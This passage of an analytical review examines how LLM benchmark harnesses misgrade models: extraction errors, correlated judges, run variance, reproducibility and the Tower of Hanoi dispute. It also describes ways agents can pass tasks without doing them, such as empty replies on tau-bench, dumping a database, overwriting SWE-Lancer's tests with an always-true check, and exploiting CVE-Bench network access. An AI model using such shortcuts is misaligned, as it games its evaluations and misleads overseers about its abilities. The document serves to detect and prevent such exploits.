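| Gemma-3-27B | 80 | 80 | 82 | 93 |

Gemma scored higher than Qwen on MMLU when the team used extraction patterns to grade the answers, but five points lower when a human reader graded them. The averaged verdicts of three judge models gave scores within two points of the human reader's for every model and test.

The published scores and correlations imply that the patterns never passed an answer that the reader rejected, so all their mistakes were false failures. Their sensitivity on GSM8K was 62% for Llama, 66% for Qwen and 88% for Gemma. Correcting all three models' scores with the pooled sensitivity of 72% would give Gemma an impossible score of 114%.

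These conclusions are possible because the reader checked a random sample for every model, including answers that the patterns had passed. The report mentions neither a second reader nor blinding, so the size of the reader's error is unknown. Such error hardly affects the finding on GSM8K, where the gaps reach 35 points, but one or two mistakes could account for the judge models' whole difference from the human score. A sample of 100 questions is too small to show that Qwen is better than Gemma on MMLU as a whole, but if the reader was right, the patterns ranked the two wrongly on these 100.

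In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) used GPT-4o to extract answers from replies to logic problems, then had it judge whether 100 of the extractions were faithful. It flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten random unflagged cases, and found one clear error and one doubtful case, both among the flagged ones. From this, Rabern and colleagues report an accuracy of 98–99%.

That figure assumes that all 95 unflagged extractions were correct, but a person had checked only ten of them. If 23 of the 95 were wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no errors in a sample of ten. The human readings alone are therefore consistent with an accuracy from about 75% to 99%. The upper end is more plausible because GPT-4o probably flagged some of the errors, but nobody measured how many it misses. Its checks may also not be independent of the extraction, because a model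 that misreads a reply while extracting the answer may misread it again while checking. If a person had read all 100 cases and found one error, the interval for the error rate would have been 0.2% to 5.4%.

### Mistakes by readers and by checking models

Corrections such as those of Lee and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth, so the readers' mistakes pass into the corrected score. If the harness is already accurate, even a careful reader can make the score less accurate. Suppose the harness is wrong on 2% of replies and the reader on 3%, independently. They will disagree on about 4.9% of replies, and the reader will be wrong in 60% of those disagreements. A tester who counts every disagreement as a harness error will report more than twice the harness's true error rate.

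Someone should therefore reread every disagreement, this time with both verdicts and the reference answer in view. Rereading a few agreements is also worthwhile, because the reader and the harness can rely on the same faulty answer key. Adding replies whose correct verdict is already known to the check gives an estimate of the reader's error rate. Two readers who misunderstand the instructions in the same way will have a high kappa but fail these control cases.

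The reader also needs enough knowledge for the task. Almost anyone can record which letter a reply gives as its answer, but judging a proof takes a mathematician. Where experts are scarce, it makes sense to have other readers check the extraction and keep the experts for grading.

Language models can read far more replies than people can, but they may share the mistakes of the models they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model as a judge, with its own answers as the key for grading other models. Every judge overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company or family, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated stronger models. A judge given a reliable reference answer is less likely to make this error, though it can still misread a reply. The study recommends measuring the error rate separately for each pair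 of judge and tested model.

Crayton used two models from different developers as raters. They gave the same label to 95% of 1,200 replies, but Crayton points out that this does not show that either was right. A model is more useful for selecting suspicious replies for people to read. Preferably, this model comes from a different family than both the tested model and the grader.

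## Which tests of the harness separate an artefact from genuine behaviour?

A manual check can show that a verdict is wrong, but not how the model would have scored under a different setup. To find that out, testers have to experiment on the harness, using inputs whose correct result they know or changing one condition at a time. The table lists seven such tests, roughly from least to most resource-intensive. The first four need few or no new replies from the model.

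| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution, which must pass | Impossible tasks, broken environments | Graders that reject other correct solutions |
| Agent that does nothing, which must fail | Points awarded for no work | Shortcuts that take some effort |
| Paired inputs with a known relation | Verdicts that depend on the wrong feature | Errors that affect both inputs alike |
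| Second, independent grader | Individual wrong verdicts | Mistakes that both graders make |
| Repeat runs | Differences due to chance | Faults that recur in every run |
| Reproduction of a published score | Large deviations from another harness | Which of the two harnesses is right |
| One changed setting, same model | The effect of that setting | Whether the test still measures the same ability |

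### Solutions that must pass and agents that must fail

A reference solution should go through the same steps as a model's answer. If it fails, the fault lies in the task, the environment or the grader. It also has to keep passing over time. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section had broken because the websites had changed. They report that this lowered the score of an agent called UI-TARS by 28 percentage points. Thirteen tasks are 28% of 46, so the loss could be that large only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13. Rerunning reference solutions before each series of tests is an easy way to find broken tasks.

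When a task's original solution passes, this shows only that the task has a solution that the grader accepts. For example, the SWE-bench task with the `get_annotation` function is faulty, but its original solution passes.

Running an agent that does nothing is a test for the opposite error. Some tasks in tau-bench are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The harness counts such a task as solved if the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns only empty replies passes. Zhu and colleagues found that this agent passes 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

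The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful despite this comparison. It may have completed many of the possible tasks while wrongly granting some of the impossible requests, and the total score does not distinguish these outcomes. An agent that refuses every impossible request and completes half of the other tasks scores 69%, of which 38 points require no action. The impossible tasks are a useful test of whether an agent knows when to refuse, so it is better to keep them, report the two groups separately, and require evidence that the agent looked up the relevant rule before it refused.

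Testers also need a few agents designed to cheat, because an agent that does nothing would miss some faults. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the grader only searches the reply for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password. It could score 100% without solving anything by replacing the tests with a statement that is always true.

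Sometimes the first sign of an artefact is a suspicious pattern in trial runs. While revising CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed one kind of attack, in which they had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The agents could reach the server directly because it was on the same network. Success rates fell by 10% after the team blocked direct access.

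### Paired inputs and a second grader

Testers can also check a grader by giving it two inputs whose verdicts must be related in a known way. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. For example, the grader must give the same verdict to two replies that differ only in writing "$7" or "$7.00", and different verdicts to a correct reply and the same reply with "not" inserted before the answer.

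Such a pair would have exposed another fault in CVE-Bench. In one kind of attack, the agent tests a guess about a database's contents by inserting a SLEEP command that delays the database only if the guess is right. The grader checked only whether the word SLEEP appeared in the database log. A tester could have submitted one query that executed the command and another that contained the word but never executed it. The grader would have passed both, when it should have passed only the first. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this fault inflated performance by 32.5%.

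Test inputs have to be able to distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one. KernelBench tests whether models can write correct programs for graphics processors. It ran each program on random numbers but always in the same array shapes and memory layouts, so a program that worked only for those shapes could pass. A re-examination of published solutions found that the test had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also warn against testing the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, on negative numbers alone, because a program that always returns zero would pass.

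Knowing how two inputs are related is not always enough to predict how a model's scores on them will compare. A mathematics problem and its exact translation have the same answer, but a model may be better at one of the languages, so the gap between English and French scores on MGSM did not by itself show whether the harness or the model caused it.

A second grader, such as a larger set of tests for programming tasks, can check verdicts on stored replies without any such relation. According to earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct solution, and 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. A small error rate can affect many positions because neighbouring agents have similar scores.

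Comparing graders can expose a grading error only if the graders don't share its cause. Two judge models given the same faulty answer key will both reject a correct answer, as GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge did on the Omni-MATH problems with missing images.

### Sixty thousand runs of the same tasks

Before attributing a change in score to a fault, a tester needs to know how much the score varies when nothing changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures and repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. Within a combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation across the ten repeats was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

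Setting the temperature to 0 to make results repeatable does not remove this variation, and it can lower scores. In a simple scaffold called nano-agent, the model DeepSWE-preview scored between 18.2% and 21.4% at temperature 0. Its average was 20.4%, 11 points below its average of 31.4% at the recommended temperature of 1.0.

Small differences between runs grow because each step of an agent depends on the text before it. In two runs of one task at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

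The number of runs needed to detect a real difference of δ points between two agents is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

per agent, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With the median σ of 1.5 points, a tester needs nine runs per agent to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. That is expensive, since the study used about 426,000 tokens per task attempt, or 213 million for one run of all 500 tasks.

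These numbers apply only to comparisons on the same 500 tasks. As an estimate of performance on similar tasks, a single run at 34% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If σ is 1.5 points, even unlimited repeats would reduce that error only to about 1.5 points, because the choice of tasks would still add chance error.

Repeats also show which tasks deserve a closer look. Suppose an agent solves a task in c of m runs. The chance that at least one of k runs chosen from these succeeds, and the chance that all k succeed, are

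pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's figures are the averages over all tasks. For a task solved in four of ten runs, pass@5 is 97.6% and pass^5 is zero. With DeepSWE-preview in the scaffold R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues found a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A task that an agent solves honestly in even one run cannot be impossible, whereas one that every agent fails in every run may be.

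Variation between runs can come from the environment as well as the model. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times and found a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index. It attributes 60.5% of the variance to the automatic check of whether the agent had completed the task, and much less to its judge's scores. The paper describes the variation as concentrated in a small set of scenarios, but the agent's pass/fail result changed between runs on 16 of the 32 scenarios.

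In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model's scores on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679. The study rules out randomness in the environment because it reset the software to an identical state before each run, but a page could still load slowly or a connection could drop during the run. A tester could check for this by replaying the commands from a successful run several times. If the replays got different scores, the environment would be at least partly responsible.

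Low variation is no proof that a harness works, because a faulty extraction pattern makes the same mistake in every run.

### Reproducing a published score

Another way to check a harness is to test a model for which someone else has published a score. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, did this before comparing their own models with others. Their models are diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a text instead of always writing from left to right. They tested four existing models of this kind and compared the results with the developers' figures. Across 18 comparisons, the median absolute difference was about 2 points, but two differences exceeded 13:

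| Model and test | Published (%) | Reproduced (%) | Known difference in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 57.9 | 44.5 | Random sampling, no cut-off at stop strings, extra cleaning of the code |
| Dream-Coder-7B, MBPP | 75.9 | 62.4 | 378 problems instead of 500 |

MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short programming tasks. The MBPP comparison uses different problem sets, so a gap there does not show that either harness made an error. Differences in method could explain the HumanEval gap, but showing this would require a run with the developers' settings. Xue and colleagues used one procedure for every model, which is reasonable for a comparison.

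The median difference of about 2 points between reproduced and published scores ignores direction. On programming tests, 10 of the 12 reproduced scores were lower than the published ones, while on general knowledge and arithmetic, three of six were higher. The harness may therefore score the competing models' code somewhat too low, which matters most where the new models have only a small lead. On MBPP, dQwen3.5-2B scored 34.2% and its competitor CoDA 33.8%, a difference of two problems. CoDA's published score was 35.2%, higher than dQwen3.5-2B's.

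Agreement with a published score would have been reassuring but not conclusive, because two harnesses can use the same faulty answer key and a developer may have published the best of several runs.

### Changing one setting

When two harnesses give different results, changing one setting at a time can show why. Xue and colleagues repeated their MBPP tests, changing only the prompt format. The usual format puts the program between a begin marker and an end marker, and the alternative uses an ordinary Python code block. Scores changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points. They conclude that the relative picture is broadly unchanged, and most comparisons support this. But CoDA rose to 37.0% and dQwen3.5-2B only to 34.4%, so dQwen3.5-2B's narrow lead became a deficit of 2.6 points. With this format for MBPP, dQwen3.5-2B would beat CoDA on five of the seven tests, not six as claimed. Its leads on those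 five are large and do not depend on the MBPP format.

The scaffold can affect scores far more. The model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, so the lower score alone would underestimate the model by almost 29 points. The standard deviations over ten runs each were 1.1 and 1.5 points, too small for chance to explain the gap.

If a model does well in one legitimate setup, a poor score in another does not show that it lacks the ability. But if it does poorly in both, some other fault could still be responsible. Changing a setting can also change what the test measures. For example, a higher memory limit prevents crashes but also allows new strategies. This problem is central to a dispute over puzzles.

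### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A simulator checked every move in the model's list. On this and three other puzzles, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The models also reasoned less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

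Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test instead. Claude Opus wrote most of this comment. One of its arguments is that the models could not fit their solutions into the permitted reply. N disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
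| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

The limit therefore makes 13 disks impossible, and the Apple team removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from its revised paper. But most of the models had failed before nine disks. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks, on the assumption that a model writes out the whole list again at every step. Lawsen withdrew this estimate after readers pointed out that models do not do so.

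The reasoning before the list also uses tokens, so the list's length alone does not rule out truncation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens and found no truncated replies.

Lawsen's revised argument is that models decide to stop early. The evidence is a reply from someone else's replication, in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer short. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first error came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. A model that stopped only to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list, not an illegal move. Their reply is convincing as long as the simulator did not count the end of a shortened list as an error.

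It is less clear how the team counted unusual replies. They took 25 samples per puzzle size and filtered them for the requested format. DeepSeek-R1's reported accuracy with eight disks was 18.2%, which is impossible with 25 samples because each is worth 4 percentage points. The figure fits 4 correct answers out of 22, which suggests that the filter removed some samples. If it removed shortened lists, the team did not count them as failures, contrary to Lawsen's objection.

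The share of complete solutions can fall sharply without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, it completes the puzzle in 28% of attempts with seven disks, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. To test whether random errors caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. It still failed at eight disks, but this setting removes only random choices between tokens, and the model can still make mistakes. Their better evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with 12, which a constant error rate would not predict.

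The critics were right about River Crossing. There, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. A solution exists only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The original test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible, and scored every reply to them as a failure. Looking for a reference solution to each puzzle would have revealed this before anyone ran a model. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, but it attributes the change to a shift in "puzzle dynamics" instead of saying that the larger puzzles had no solution. It maintains that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, although three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

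Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks instead of listing the moves themselves. They did so with "very high accuracy", although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but carrying it out for hundreds of moves is a different ability. The result is consistent with the earlier finding by Shojaee and colleagues that giving models the method in the prompt did not help them list the moves correctly.

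In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) kept the original task but asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. Over ten trials per size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The length of a single reply therefore cannot fully explain the failures, at least for this model. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often using legal moves to shift disks back and forth.

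On River Crossing, the same team used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes less planning than its length suggests, because the solver can repeat one pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. But it requires almost 200 correct moves, so long solutions alone do not make these models fail. The hardest puzzles, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, have few valid solutions. Gemini had little trouble with puzzles with a boat for two, the size Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs. The early failures on River Crossing therefore do not generalise from the models Apple tested to all reasoning models.

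Several models from the first half of 2025 could not reliably list the moves for about eight disks without tools, and neither the token limit nor the length of a single reply explains this. This narrower finding doesn't establish a fundamental barrier, and it provides little evidence about later models.

### Gains measured from a low baseline

A harness fault can also make a model appear to improve. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, and rewards it for correct answers. In 2025, several papers reported large gains from weak training signals, such as random rewards, a single example or the model's own confidence. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on such training and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than the official Qwen reports or other standard tests did. In several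 cases, the trained model scored lower than the original did when properly tested. Better prompts, recommended temperatures and more reliable answer extraction could therefore produce the same gains without training.

Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of maths problems, but the harness can parse only 70% of its correct answers. The reported score is 49%. If training teaches the model only the expected answer format, so that the harness can parse 98% of its correct answers, the score rises to 68.6%. The gain of almost 20 points comes entirely from formatting, even though the same harness tested both models. It helps users who need that format, but it should not be reported as an improvement in reasoning.

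Training may have had a real effect even when the baseline is low. To check, a tester can give the original and trained models the same prompts, including the one that the original's developers recommend, and report the unreadable replies for each combination of model and prompt. If the gain disappears whenever the original's replies are readable, the training mainly taught the model the format.

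Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come close to such a comparison on factual questions. They compared accuracy only on questions for which both models gave an answer that the harness could extract:

| Models compared | Questions without an answer | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → RL-Reasoning-32B | 2,492 → 63 | 17.4% → 17.1% |
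| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 480 → 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% |

The trained Qwen model answered far more questions than its counterpart but was no more accurate on those that both answered. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate on the questions that both models in its pair answered, so its greater readiness to answer does not explain its whole advantage. However, the models in each pair differ in more than reinforcement learning, and these questions are factual, while the disputed gains were mainly in mathematics.

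Tu and colleagues also found that papers sometimes allow the trained model more attempts than the original. When they matched the number of attempts, the prompts and the versions of the test, several well-known gains shrank or disappeared. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the reported and reproduced scores differed by 7.9 points for STILL-3 and 6.1 points for Polaris-7B, both trained models. Each difference amounts to only about two problems, and some papers had used a different measure, so not all of the difference reflects an inflated result. Tu and colleagues still consider the training effective, citing studies in which it produced solutions that the original model did not find even with many attempts.

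*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the gains from random rewards. It found evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen common mathematics tests during its original training. On new problems that the model could not have seen, accurate rewards steadily improved it, but random or wrong rewards did not. This suggests that the gains came partly from remembered answers. It does not refute the low-baseline explanation, because random rewards cannot raise the score by improving formatting if the harness already reads the untrained model's answers correctly. Both faults could have contributed to the gains.

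*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting conclusions about such training to how well the model already fits the task. If so, a result from one family of models and one kind of problem should be tested again before it is applied to others.

### A genuine ceiling and false successes

Testers can also blame the harness for something the model did. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) describes this mistake and its opposite in a single project. The agent harness's scores stuck at 90.5% of the best known result because the model always chose the same text-encoding component, but the developers first suspected their own code.

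Repeat runs could not have shown whether the harness or the model was responsible, since a fixed limit in the harness and a model that always chooses the same component would both produce the same score each time. A direct test would be to write a solution with a better component by hand and submit it. A score above 90.5% would show that the harness can record higher scores and that the limit comes from the model's choice of component. Telling the model to use another component would then show whether it can score higher.

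The same harness also recorded failed scripts as successes, because a default value in one component hid the verdict that another computed. The fault was not revealed by unit tests, which check parts of a program separately, by integration tests, which check the parts together, or by reading the output. The developers found it only by searching the database. A script written to crash is the obvious control, provided that the tester checks the verdict in the final database and not just the message from one component.

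Testers suspected the ceiling because it was disappointing, while the false successes made the agents look better. Controls that must pass and controls that must fail don't depend on what testers hope to see, and a harness can run both automatically after every change to its code. This project's output format changed 13 times in five weeks, and each change could have introduced a new fault.
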